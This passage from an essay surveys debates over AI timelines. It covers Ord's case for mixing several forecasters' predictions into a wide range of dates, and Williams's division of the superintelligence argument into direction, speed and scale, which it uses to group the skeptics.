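In his March 2026 Forethought essay, Ord argues that a narrow range of dates is unreasonable when so many informed people disagree, because it assumes that the others are almost certainly wrong. The leading forecasters themselves have wide ranges. Ord suggests that mixing the three forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023, instead of choosing one, is a reasonable option.

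As a rough model, suppose each forecaster is equally likely to be right and each forecast gives a constant chance per year. The median of that mixture is then between 11 and 12 years after 2023, and its 80% interval runs from a little over one year to more than 70. If three years pass without remote work being automated, the weight on Kokotajlo's forecast should fall only from 33% to about 25%. Waiting is therefore a slow way to settle the argument, and we can learn much more by measuring what AI can do in the meantime.

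Ord stresses that a wide range of possible dates doesn't permit people to assume whichever one suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if there will be no eruption, even though that is more likely. He applies the same reasoning to long projects. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

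This approach treats the forecasters as equally well informed, so if one of them has better evidence, mixing in the others makes the forecast worse. Ord also wrote before the events that led several forecasters to shorten their timelines. His argument still supports a wide range, but not necessarily the one he gave in March.

### Direction, speed and scale

In his November 2026 essay, Williams divides the case for imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will transform the world soon afterward. Each claim is about the speed and scale of a change as well as its direction. Williams calls his own position "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle do whatever people can, but he doubts that self-improvement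 will be as fast, superintelligence as powerful or the transformation as sudden as believers expect.

This distinction is a better way to group the skeptics than the dates they forecast. Landgrebe and Smith dispute the direction because they think no machine will ever equal the mind, while Erdil, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute the speed. A new proof or a better robot should make someone who doubts the direction less confident, but it might not change the view of someone who expects the same inventions to spread slowly.

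Williams thinks the agreement on direction is hugely important, and that skeptics have to allow that the believers might be right about the rest. But forecasters who agree on direction can still disagree widely about timing. The skeptics in the 2023 study expected AI to surpass people at nearly all intellectual work by 2100 and eventually to replace them as the main force in the world, but their median date for that replacement was four centuries later than the other group's. A government that accepted the direction but expected the change in 2450 would have no reason to act on it now.
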